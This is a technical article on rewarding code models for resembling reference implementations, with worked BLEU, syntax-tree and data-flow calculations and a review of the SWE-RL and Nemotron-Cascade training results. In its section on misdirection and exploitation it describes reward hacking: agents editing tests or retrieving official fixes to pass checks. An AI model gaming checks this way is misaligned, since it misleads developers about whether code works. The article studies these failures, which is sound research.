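# Rewarding code for resembling a reference implementation: how the score misleads and what can replace it

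## Rewards, reference code and the behaviour that is wanted

Large language models first learn to write software through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and source code. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a scoring rule (the *reward*) gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scoring rule decides what the model learns in this stage. One rule that takes little compute is a *similarity reward*, which scores a program by how closely it resembles a *reference implementation*, a program or patch that people have already accepted as correct. Its weakness is that it measures resemblance to working code, while users want code that works.

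### How a reward trains a code model

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given task. Each training step starts with a batch of tasks, such as bug reports together with the code that contains the bugs. The policy samples several complete attempts, or *rollouts*, for each task. A rollout may be a single answer or a long run in which the model acts as an agent, opening files and running commands before it submits a patch. Each rollout receives a numerical reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the next step samples from the updated policy.

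DeepSeek described one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the first model was trained for 10,400 steps, so about 5.3 million rollouts had to be scored. Answers to programming questions were scored by running them against a fixed set of test cases. The compute needed for each score matters a good deal at that volume.

DeepSeek's run used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from the company's earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that scores each rollout relative to the others for the same task. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

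$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four patches for one bug score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give the same advantages as any other four evenly spaced scores, because the formula discards the absolute level and the scale and keeps only the relative spacing. If all the scores in a group are equal, the group contributes nothing to the update, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. A pass/fail reward on a hard task often gives every rollout a zero, so the model learns nothing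 from the group. A similarity reward almost never gives equal scores, since two different patches rarely resemble the reference to the same degree. The model therefore keeps learning even when every patch in the group is broken, and the broken patch that looks most like the reference is reinforced most strongly.

### The behaviour, the reference and the check

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The behaviour the user wants is a relation between inputs and outputs, in which the output for any list of numbers is its largest member. A reference implementation is one program with that behaviour, such as a loop that goes through the list and keeps the largest number found so far. A check is a procedure meant to detect the behaviour in a new program, such as two tests requiring that [3, 1, 2] gives 3 and [5] gives 5.

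A loop that starts from zero instead of the first element passes both tests but returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. It is a *false positive*, a wrong program that the check accepts. Checks also produce *false negatives*, correct programs that they reject. For example, a test might require the exact error message that the reference prints for an empty list, even though the user didn't specify one. *Functional correctness* means that code does what the task requires on every relevant input. It depends only on the code's behaviour, and neither the reference nor the check defines it.

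In real training data, all three usually come from a pull request, a proposed change to a software repository. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the linked issue states the problem, the merged patch supplies an expert's solution, and the accompanying tests can serve as the check. Each of these can be flawed. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) reports issues that were only a few words long or pointed to private Slack discussions, and tests that required a typing error as the expected output. Reference solutions are sometimes wrong too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites bug reports about faulty ones in MBPP+, a collection of short Python exercises with tests. Even a reference that passes every test may fail on inputs the tests don't cover. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls a test suite "error-free" but warns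 that a finite suite cannot establish correctness on every input.

*HEC* (2025) defines two programs as *functionally equivalent* if and only if they produce identical outputs for all possible inputs, whatever their syntax or structure. Infinitely many programs can produce the same behaviour. For example, a program can find the largest number in a list by sorting the list and taking the last element, or by calling a built-in function. A programmer can also keep renaming variables or inserting lines that have no effect, which changes the text but not the behaviour. The reference is only one of these programs. A similarity reward measures how closely a program resembles it, although the user cares only whether the two are functionally equivalent.

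Why not reward equivalence itself? Because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent, a consequence of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Proofs are still possible for a lot of real code, and running two programs on the same input can expose a difference. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) accordingly settles for approximate equivalence. It counts a program $f$ as equivalent to the target $f^\star$ when the two disagree on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of inputs drawn from a distribution $\mu$:

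$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[f(x) \neq f^\star(x)] \leq \epsilon$$

Agreement on a random sample of inputs is then evidence for this weaker relation, and a larger sample gives stronger evidence. A program that errs on 5% of inputs has about an 86% chance ($0.95^3$) of passing three randomly drawn tests, but only a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred.

A trainer can run a reference implementation and compare outputs, as *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) does to catch programs that behave differently, or can compare the code without running it. A similarity reward uses the second method.

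### Proxies, misspecification, hacking and Goodhart's law

Any score that training can compute is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the goal it stands for. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the proxies for code by where the score comes from. Some scores come from external tools such as compilers and test runners. A reward that comes from running the code, usually on tests, is an *execution-based reward*. Other scores come from comparing the code with a reference, either as text or by structure. Comparing structure gives a *structural reward*, and one way to do it is with an *abstract syntax tree* (AST), which represents the grammatical structure of the code. The remaining scores come from learned evaluators, which are models that grade code. Rewards from comparison, or from a grader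 that only reads the program, are *execution-free* because they don't require running it. A more demanding option is a *formal specification*, a machine-readable statement of what the program must do. A *verifier* then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for all inputs.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward misspecification* as any failure of the proxy reward to preserve the true objective's ordering. Rewarding textual resemblance is misspecified in this sense, as the list example shows. The wrong program, the loop that starts from zero, differs from the reference by only a few characters, while the correct built-in call shares almost no text with it, so resemblance ranks the wrong program higher.

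*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward without achieving the intended goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. In one example, a robot cleans a house where three rooms matter equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning those two rooms does twice as much good. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, provided that its omissions cannot reverse a ranking.

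*Goodhart's law* is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. In training, this means that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once a policy optimises it. A proxy is a quantity, misspecification is a flaw in that quantity, reward hacking is behaviour that gains reward from the flaw, and Goodhart's law is the tendency for the flaw to matter more as optimisation continues.

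People also use "reward hacking" for something that involves no reward. The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* separates cases where training reinforces behaviour that a flawed reward scores highly from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. The two often occur together, but a model may cheat on a task without a flawed reward having taught it to, so cheating in use is weak evidence about the training reward.

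### Misdirection and exploitation

A flawed reward can *misdirect* learning even when the model is only attempting the task. Some wrong programs score well, and the updates strengthen them. *Exploitation* begins when the model's behaviour comes to target the flaw, for instance by editing the tests or looking up the official fix instead of finding the bug. The Qwen Team makes a similar distinction between false positives that arise passively from deficient tests and agents that actively use leaked information. Exploitation needs no hidden motive. *Countdown-Code* (2026) distinguishes it from scheming, in which a model pursues aims at odds with its designer's, because a model that hacks its reward is optimising exactly what it was trained to optimise.

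Zhang found misdirected rewards but no sign that the model learned to exploit them. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with GRPO on 250 Python exercises, using five random seeds and 400 steps. One reward required a program to pass the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other required it to pass roughly a hundred automatically generated tests. The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and an audit of all of them verified real bugs in about 48%. The share of such programs was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow, and the model had been producing the same wrong outputs before any training. On held-out exercises, the two versions finished 0.20 percentage points apart.

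That is good evidence that a model can be rewarded for wrong code more than a thousand times without learning to seek out the reward's errors. It covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that scale. Larger agents with more freedom behave differently. The Qwen Team reviewed one of its own models' runs on repository tasks and found that 4.3% involved retrieving an existing solution. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

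The remedy for misdirection is a better measure, such as more tests. Exploitation also requires removing the means of exploiting the reward. For example, the Qwen Team deletes later commits from repository histories and cuts network access where a task does not need it. A similarity reward can misdirect from the first training step, before the policy has learned anything about how it is scored, if it ranks a wrong program that resembles the reference above a correct one that does not.

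### Why reference code is a tempting yardstick

Reference code is attractive largely because it is plentiful. Public repositories hold millions of changes that a maintainer reviewed and merged, and each can serve as an answer to compare against. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used patch similarity as its reward because running real projects took substantial resources and runnable environments were scarce. It gathered 24 million merged pull requests and kept about 11 million after filtering.

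Testing a code change requires the right version of the language and the project's dependencies, build tools and configuration, which a pull request seldom includes in working order. To supply these at scale, Chen and colleagues started from 33.3 million pull requests made between 2021 and 2025, discarded those that were too large or had no recognisable tests, gave priority to those with a linked issue, and arrived at about 1 million candidates. An AI agent then tried to build an environment for each candidate on a separate cloud machine and succeeded for 75.9% of them. A further batch of changes with no linked issue brought the total to 807,693 runnable environments, or 2.4% of the original number of pull requests.

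Most of that loss happened in the filtering, so the figure does not mean that 97% of public code fails to run. But a similarity reward can use a change that has no tests, whereas an execution-based reward needs someone to write them first. Similarity scoring also takes less compute, because it compares two files instead of running a build and tests for each of several million rollouts.

The scarcity argument is weaker now than in early 2025, because hundreds of thousands of environments now exist for ordinary bug fixing. It still holds where there is nothing to run, as in completing code fragments or repairing security flaws that no test covers. Masud and colleagues accept similarity as a reward in such settings, provided developers check whether it tracks success on the real task and do not treat it as evidence of correctness.

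## How similarity to reference code is calculated

A similarity reward uses a formula to score how similar two pieces of code are. The formulas differ mainly in how much information they discard before comparing. The simplest compare the raw text. Others ignore names and layout and compare the code's syntactic structure, or how values move through the program, in the hope that these better reflect what the program does.

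One small example can run through all of them. The task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the reference implementation is the Python statement `return a if a > b else b`, which returns `a` when `a` is greater than `b` and returns `b` otherwise. Suppose a policy produces three candidates:

- `return a if a < b else b` has the comparison sign reversed, so it returns the smaller number.
- `return b if a > b else a` has the two results swapped, so it also returns the smaller number.
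- `return max(a, b)` calls Python's built-in function and is correct.

A useful reward would rank `return max(a, b)` first. None of the scores worked out below does.

### Comparing the text

*Exact match* gives 1 if the candidate and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise, so all three candidates score 0. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) argue in *CodeBLEU* that exact match is too strict because it fails code that expresses the same logic differently. It is also a poor training signal for GRPO, since almost every rollout scores 0. The other formulas all give partial credit.

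*BLEU* dates from 2002, when researchers in machine translation wanted a quick way to compare a translation with a human one. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which for code are the names, keywords and symbols. For each length $n$ from 1 to 4, it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's runs of $n$ consecutive tokens that also occur in the reference. A run that the candidate repeats earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it. The score is

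$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right)$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the candidate. The exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. The brevity penalty, BP, stops a very short candidate from scoring well by containing only a few safe tokens.

The reference has eight tokens. The candidate with the reversed sign matches 7 of 8 single tokens, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 runs of four tokens. The product of these fractions is 1/16, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.50. One wrong token halves the score because it is in four of the five runs of four. The candidate with swapped results gets 8/8, 4/7, 3/6 and 2/5, for a score of 0.58. The correct `return max(a, b)` shares the tokens `return`, `a` and `b` with the reference but no pairs,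 so its score is 0.

That zero is partly an artefact of the default version of BLEU. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) notes that this version gives 0 to any candidate that shares no run of four tokens with the reference, even one that differs from a seven-token reference only in the middle token. Smoothed versions avoid this, but all versions ignore layout and any ordering that extends beyond four tokens.

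Python's standard library offers another way to compare text, which SWE-RL uses to compare patches. The `SequenceMatcher` class in Python's *difflib* module extends a method that Ratcliff and Obershelp published in the late 1980s. It finds the longest block that both texts contain, then repeats the search in what lies to the left of that block and in what lies to the right, until nothing more matches. If the matched blocks contain $M$ characters and the two texts contain $T$ characters between them, the score is

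$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

The reference and the candidate with the reversed sign have 24 characters each. Their longest common block is `return a if a` and the space after it, which is 14 characters. After the sign, both have a space and `b else b`, which adds 9. So $M$ is 23 and the score is 46/48, or 0.96. If the results are swapped instead, $M$ is 22 and the score is 44/48, or 0.92.

The correct candidate has 16 characters. The longest matching block is `return` and the space after it (7 characters), and the next is a space followed by `b` (2 characters). Two single letters between these blocks also match. One is the `a` in `max`, which matches the first `a` in the reference only by coincidence. In total, 11 characters match, so the score is 22/40, or 0.55.

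Two details of the class matter when it serves as a reward. First, the order of the two texts can change the result. Python's documentation gives the example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 in that order and 0.5 in reverse. Second, when a sequence has at least 200 items, the class by default treats an item as junk if its repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence. In a 200-character patch, that means any character that occurs four or more times, which includes most common letters. A matching block then has to contain at least one rarer character to count. A trainer can switch this rule off, or compare whole lines instead of characters.

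### Comparing syntax trees

A text comparison gives a space the same weight as a comparison sign, and it marks a program down for choosing other variable names. Structural rewards try to avoid both problems by comparing abstract syntax trees. With the names removed, the tree of the reference statement looks like this:

```
return
└─ conditional expression
   ├─ greater-than
   │  ├─ name
   │  └─ name
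   ├─ name
   └─ name
```

The structural part of CodeBLEU collects every subtree of the reference, meaning a node together with everything below it, and checks how many of them the candidate contains:

$$\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} = \frac{\text{number of candidate subtrees that match the reference}}{\text{number of subtrees in the reference}}$$

Ren and colleagues ignore the leaves of the tree, which hold the names of variables and functions, because they want to compare structure and consider naming unimportant. The reference statement has four subtrees, counting the one for the whole file: the file, the return statement, the conditional expression and the comparison. The candidate with the results swapped differs only in names, so it matches all four. `return max(a, b)` matches none of them. Its return statement doesn't count as a match because that subtree includes the function call below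 it, which the reference doesn't have.

The candidate with the reversed sign also scores 4 of 4 when grammar is compared. Microsoft's code for this score compares subtrees in the form that the parser Tree-sitter prints. Tree-sitter's guide *Creating parsers* explains that this form shows only named nodes and omits anonymous ones, which are tokens such as brackets that the grammar spells out as plain strings. Python's comparison signs are also plain strings, so `a > b` and `a < b` print identically.

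The code also differs from the formula in how it counts matches. It counts a reference subtree as found if it occurs anywhere in the candidate, even if that occurrence has already been matched. A single comparison in the candidate can therefore match ten comparisons of the same form in the reference.

The denominator counts only the reference's subtrees, so the score measures *recall*, the share of the reference that appears in the candidate. Extra code in the candidate doesn't lower it. BLEU's $p_n$ instead measures the share of the candidate that appears in the reference. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses the subtree fraction in the reward for its system, PPOCoder, and *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the reward for a model that repairs security flaws.

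Other tree scores take the size of both programs' trees into account. RUBY, as Evtikhiev and Sokolov describe it, includes one based on *tree edit distance*, the smallest number of node edits that turns one tree into the other. It divides this distance by the combined size of the two trees and subtracts the result from 1. *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* develops a score on the same principle. If the nodes carry only their types, three edits turn the reference's seven-node tree into the five-node tree of `return max(a, b)`: relabel the conditional expression as a call, delete the comparison node, and delete one of the names. The score is 1 − 3/12, or 0.75, while CodeBLEU's tree match gives 0.

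### VeriSeek's matching algorithm

The most fully specified structural reward comes from hardware design. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VeriSeek to write Verilog, a language that describes digital circuits. Their program first cleans each syntax tree. It keeps the types of statements and operators and the hierarchy of modules, and it discards variable names and constant values. A recursive procedure then compares two cleaned trees, starting from their roots:

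1. If the roots have different types, return 0.
2. If they have the same type and neither has children, return 1.
3. Otherwise, take each child of the first root in turn. Compare it, by this same procedure, with every child of the second root that has the same type and no partner yet. Pair it with the one that gives the highest score, provided that score is above 0.
4. Add up the scores of the pairs and divide by the number of children of whichever root has more.

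In symbols, if $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the children of roots $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the same type, and $P$ is the set of pairs,

$$\text{sim}(t_1, t_2) = \frac{1}{\max(|C_1|, |C_2|)} \sum_{(c_1, c_2) \in P} \text{sim}(c_1, c_2)$$

Surplus code lowers the score, unlike in a recall measure, because the calculation divides by the larger number of children. The reward is 10 times the similarity. Code that the parser cannot turn into a tree gets −5, and output that is not Verilog at all gets −10.

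In the Python example, the same rule gives the wrong program, `return b if a > b else a`, the full score of 1 against the reference. Both roots are return statements, so the procedure moves to their children, which are both conditional expressions. Each conditional expression has a greater-than comparison and two names as its three children. The comparisons score 1 because they have the same type and each contains two names. The remaining names pair off and score 1 each. The conditional expressions therefore score (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, and the return statements score 1/1 = 1.

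For `return max(a, b)`, the roots match again, but one root's child is a conditional expression and the other's is a function call. Their types differ, so no pair forms, the sum is 0, and the score is 0/1 = 0. The shared return statement adds nothing by itself, because a node with children scores only what its children score. The procedure works from the top down and stops at the first difference in type, so it never compares the names `a` and `b` further down.

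With the sign reversed, the conditional expressions match in type, but the greater-than node has no match because the other tree has a less-than node. The two names still match, so the score is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. This score depends on the parser. Python's own parser represents both comparisons with the same general node and puts the sign in a leaf below it. In that tree, the comparison scores 2/3 and the whole statement scores 0.89.

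Step 3 ignores the order of the children because many statements in a Verilog module describe hardware that operates in parallel. Two modules can therefore list the same statements in different orders and behave identically, yet a token comparison would rate them as quite different. Ignoring order works badly for sequential languages. In Python, adding 1 to a variable that holds 3 and then doubling it gives 8, while doubling first and then adding 1 gives 7, but the procedure scores the two versions as identical. The missing constants cause errors even in Verilog, where a counter that resets at 9 and one that resets at 15 can have the same cleaned tree.

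The pairing is also greedy. It matches each child in turn with the best partner still available, even if leaving that partner for a later child would give a higher overall score.

Averaging at every level also makes an error count for less the deeper it lies in the tree. The reference designs in VeriSeek's training set have about 18 children per node on average. One wrong leaf among 18 lowers its parent's score by 1/18. If the parent is also one of 18, the next node's score drops by 1/324, or 0.3%. An error that breaks the circuit may therefore barely lower the reward, while a valid choice that differs from the reference near the root can remove most of it.

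### Data flow, control flow and CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues saw that matching trees was not enough. In their example, the reference function calculates the mean of an array and returns the variable `y`, but the candidate returns `x`. The candidate still scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on the tree match. They therefore added a comparison of *data flow*, a record of where each variable's value comes from.

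For each occurrence of a variable, data-flow matching records which earlier variable supplied its value. It ignores the position of each occurrence and renames variables in order of appearance, so the programmer's choice of names has no effect. The score is the fraction of the reference's records that also occur in the candidate. Like the tree match, it is a recall measure in CodeBLEU, PPOCoder and SeCuRepair.

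If each statement in the running example is placed in a function with parameters `a` and `b`, the reference has six records: two for the parameters, which have no source inside the function, and four for the statement's two reads of `a` and two reads of `b`. The candidate with the reversed sign also reads each variable twice, so it scores 6/6. The candidate with swapped results scores 6/6 too. It returns the wrong variable, which is the kind of error data flow was meant to catch, but it does so in both branches, so the totals stay the same. The correct `return max(a, b)` reads each variable once, so only four of the six records match and it scores 0.67.

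Ren and colleagues present data flow as their measure of logical correctness. That description seems too generous, because the measure leaves out operators and conditions.

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = w_1 B + w_2 K + w_3 S + w_4 D$$

Here $B$ is ordinary BLEU, $S$ is the tree match, $D$ is the data-flow match, and the weights add up to 1. $K$ is BLEU on single tokens only, with keywords such as `return` and `if` counting five times as much as other tokens. $K$ is 0.95 for the reversed sign, 1.0 for the swapped results and 0.55 for the correct call. With equal weights of 0.25, CodeBLEU is 0.86, 0.90 and 0.30 for the three candidates. Evtikhiev and Sokolov use weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which favour structure. Both wrong programs then score about 0.95, and the correct one scores 0.32.

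SeCuRepair's reward is the plain average of BLEU, the tree match, the data-flow match and a score for *control flow*, the order in which statements can run. The control-flow score compares graphs of the two programs, in which each node is a statement and each arrow points to a statement that can run next. Computing an exact edit distance between the graphs would take too long during training, so Yang and colleagues use an approximation called the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel. It repeatedly combines each node's label with those of its neighbours, then compares how often each resulting label occurs in the two programs. A patch that does not parse gets a reward of 0.

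### Comparing vectors

The remaining approach turns each program into a vector, a list of numbers, and measures the angle between the two vectors. For vectors $u$ and $v$, the *cosine similarity* is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If all their entries are counts, it equals 0 when they have no features in common.

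In some versions the features are simple counts. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combines two cosine similarities in its reward. The first, weighted 0.3, compares runs of one to three tokens, with rarer runs counting more. The second, weighted 0.7, compares features of the syntax tree: how often each type of node occurs, how often each type occurs directly below each other type, and how deep the tree goes. These features don't capture the tree's overall arrangement.

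The structural cosine, computed on the tree from Python's own parser with the root at depth zero, is 0.98 for the reversed sign, 1.0 for the swapped results and 0.82 for `return max(a, b)`. The last score is higher than VeriSeek's 0 mostly because of features that almost any short Python statement has, such as variable names and a similar depth. `return a + b`, which has nothing to do with the task, gets 0.79.

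A learned *embedding* is a vector produced by a neural network trained on large amounts of code. If `max(a, b)` and the longer conditional appear in similar places in the training code, the network may give them similar vectors, which counting shared parts cannot do. But there is no formula for what the vector leaves out, so a trainer can only find out by testing pairs of programs. For example, changing a sign in the code may move the vector very little.

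### What abstraction gains and loses

| Score | Sign reversed (wrong) | Results swapped (wrong) | `max(a, b)` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 |
| SequenceMatcher | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| CodeBLEU's tree match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| VeriSeek's tree match | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Data-flow match | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
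| Cosine of tree features | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Abstracting away names has some benefit. In a function whose parameters are `x` and `y`, the statement `return x if x > y else y` is correct, but SequenceMatcher gives it 0.83, less than the 0.96 it gives the version with the reversed comparison sign. VeriSeek's rule discards names and keeps operators, so it ranks the two correctly, at 1.0 and 0.67. However, it also gives 1.0 to the program with swapped results, where the only error is in the names. SequenceMatcher scores that program slightly below 1.0.

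Studies with human graders don't show that scores steadily improve as they compare code more abstractly, either. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had developers grade the output of several code-writing models on two sets of Python tasks, then checked which scores ranked the models as the developers did. They found that ChrF, which counts shared runs of one to six characters and ignores syntax, matched the developers' rankings better than CodeBLEU. Ranking models is easier than ranking single rollouts, so this is only indirect evidence about rewards.

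A similarity score can detect errors in names, constants, operators or order only if it compares them, but comparing them also lowers the scores of correct programs that differ from the reference. Each of these features matters in some programs and not in others. A score that gave full marks to exactly the programs equivalent to the reference would have to decide functional equivalence, which is impossible in general.

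## Training software-repair models on patch similarity

SWE-RL, which Wei and colleagues at Meta released in February 2025, tested whether such an imperfect score can still train a useful model. It rewarded a language model for writing bug fixes that resembled the ones developers had merged, and did not run the code during training. NVIDIA tried a variant in December 2025. Both groups reported gains in repairing real software, and both have since turned to tests to train their software agents.

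### How SWE-RL worked

From the roughly 11 million pull requests left after filtering, Wei and colleagues selected a smaller set of "seeds" for reinforcement learning. Each seed had a linked issue describing a bug and a merged patch that served as the reference. The prompt contained the issue and the full text of the relevant files. The model reasoned about the problem, then wrote its fix as search/replace edits, which quote a passage of the existing code and give its replacement.

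A program then converted the edits into the same patch format as the reference and computed the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer breaks the required format} \\ \text{SequenceMatcher ratio to the merged patch} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The ratio runs from 0 to 1. It has to compare the changes rather than the whole files, because a one-line edit leaves more than 99% of a 1,000-line file the same, whatever the edit does. Facebook Research's published code includes this function and an alternative that compares unified diffs, the line-by-line format programmers usually use to exchange patches.

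The model was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Training used GRPO for 1,600 steps, with 32 issues per step and 16 rollouts per issue.

In an early version of the data, each prompt showed only the files that the developer had changed in the pull request. Every file in a prompt therefore needed an edit, and the model learned to edit every file it was given. Wei and colleagues corrected this by having a language model identify related files that the developer had not changed, and adding those files to the data.

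They also tried a stricter reward that gave credit only for an exact match with the merged patch. The average reward stayed near zero because the model hardly ever reproduced a developer's patch character for character. A model trained on such a reward can learn the answer format but little else.

### How much of the gain was better repair

After this training, the model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that human reviewers have checked. A fix counts as a solution only if it passes tests that the model hasn't seen. Wei and colleagues described the score as the best published at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The score depended partly on running code, though. No code ran during training, but for each issue the system sampled 500 patches and ran tests to help choose which one to submit.

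A narrower evaluation measured repair alone. The model received the files that needed changing, and tests were not used to choose among candidate patches. The original Llama model solved 5.4% of the issues, and the trained model solved 34.8%.

Much of that jump, from 5.4% to 34.8%, could be due to formatting, so it is a poor guide to how much the model's repairs improved. The original model put only 12.2% of its answers in the required format, compared with 95.6% after training, and a badly formatted answer cannot fix anything. Among answers in the correct format, the original model solved about 44% of the issues (5.4 out of 12.2) and the trained model solved 36% (34.8 out of 95.6). This doesn't show that training made the model worse at fixing bugs, because the original model may have managed the format more often on easy issues.

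The reward also favours format heavily early in training. Suppose 2 of 16 rollouts follow the format, roughly the original model's rate, and score 0.3 and 0.5, while the other 14 get −1. Under GRPO, the two usable patches have advantages of 2.4 and 2.9, and the rest have −0.4. The gap between an unusable answer and the weaker usable patch is more than six times the gap between the two usable patches.

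A fairer comparison is with a second version of the Llama model, which Meta fine-tuned on worked examples of code editing. That version had also learned the format, and it solved 29.6% of the issues. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 5.2 percentage points more, or 26 more issues out of 500. If the two results were independent samples, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors. This is decent evidence that the model learned something about repair from the similarity reward that it had not learned from imitation, but I would not call it conclusive because it comes from one benchmark.

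The trained model also improved on five kinds of task outside software repair: writing functions, using code libraries, predicting what code does, mathematics and general language understanding. The fine-tuned version got worse on average. Learning to match merged patches can't directly explain the gain in mathematics, since math problems have no patches. A more likely cause is practice at reasoning through long problems, which a different reward might have provided just as well.

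The main weakness of the reward, which Wei and colleagues acknowledged, is that it compares text and ignores whether two patches are equivalent in meaning. This may discourage the model from exploring other fixes that work equally well. The benchmark scores don't measure how much this hurt performance. Finding out would take a second training run on the same issues with tests as the reward, but most of those issues had no environment in which to run tests.

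### NVIDIA's variant

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained general-purpose models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in a series of stages, each devoted to one kind of task. Software repair came last. They kept the idea of comparing each patch with the merged one, but changed how the comparison works:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the patch matches the reference exactly} \\ 0 & \text{if it leaves the original code unchanged} \\ -1 & \text{if the parser cannot read it} \\ P(\text{yes}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

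The judge is a separate language model, Kimi-Dev-72B. It is given the issue, the code, the reference patch and the new patch, and answers a yes/no question. The reward is $P(\text{yes})$, the probability it assigns to "yes".

A model that returns the original code unchanged gets a reward of 0. Without this rule, a lenient judge might give it partial credit because the code is readable. The fixed 0 is higher than the reward for a garbled answer but never higher than the reward for a real attempt, which is a probability and so can't fall below 0.

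Wang and colleagues call the judge's score "semantic similarity", but they prompted the judge to assess whether the new patch resolves the issue and told it that the patch need not be the same as the reference. The score is therefore closer to an estimate of correctness, made with access to the reference. In principle, the judge can give full credit to a fix that looks nothing like the developer's, which SequenceMatcher cannot do.

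The repair stage raised the 14B model from 39.6% to 43.1% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four attempts per issue. One 8B model rose from 31.6% to 37.2%, and another, which always reasons at length before answering, rose from 33.3% to 38.5%. Scores in other domains barely changed. Formatting probably explains less of this gain than it did for SWE-RL, because all three models had already trained on 127,000 repair examples.

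Some other training stages also improved repair. The 14B model gained about 4.3 points from training on general human preferences, before it had received any reward for repairing software, and 3.5 points from the repair stage itself. The 8B models gained more from the repair stage than from the preference stage. Gains of a few points on this benchmark can evidently come from better general habits, such as less rambling and repetition, so they don't isolate the effect of a patch reward.

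Wang and colleagues also used text similarity to select training data, before the judge scored anything. To build the repair examples, they had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, write several patches for each issue and compared them with the merged patch. For three of their four data sources, an issue entered the fine-tuning set if at least four of eight patches scored above 0.5. For the fourth and largest source, they kept every patch above 0.5. A working fix that looked unlike the developer's therefore counted against its issue in the first three sources and was discarded in the fourth. The reinforcement learning stage used harder issues, where fewer than four of the eight patches scored above 0.5 but at least one had some similarity to the merged patch.

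### Comparing text with asking a judge

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of score. They started from an intermediate 14B model that had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning stages for mathematics and competitive programming, and trained it on repair with four versions of the reward. Two used lexical similarity, which compares the text of the patches, and two used the judge. In each pair, one version set scores below 0.5 to zero.

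They then tested each model on SWE-bench Verified with two kinds of prompt, one containing the files that needed changing and the other containing the four files that a search step ranked as most relevant. The table gives the average share of issues solved per attempt and, in brackets, the share solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | Correct files given | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
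| None (starting model) | 41.7% (55.8%) | 38.8% (54.4%) |
| Lexical | 42.6% (57.0%) | 41.2% (54.0%) |
| Lexical, with cut-off | 42.8% (58.0%) | 41.6% (55.2%) |
| Judge | 43.0% (58.6%) | 42.3% (56.4%) |
| Judge, with cut-off | 42.9% (57.0%) | 42.1% (56.8%) |

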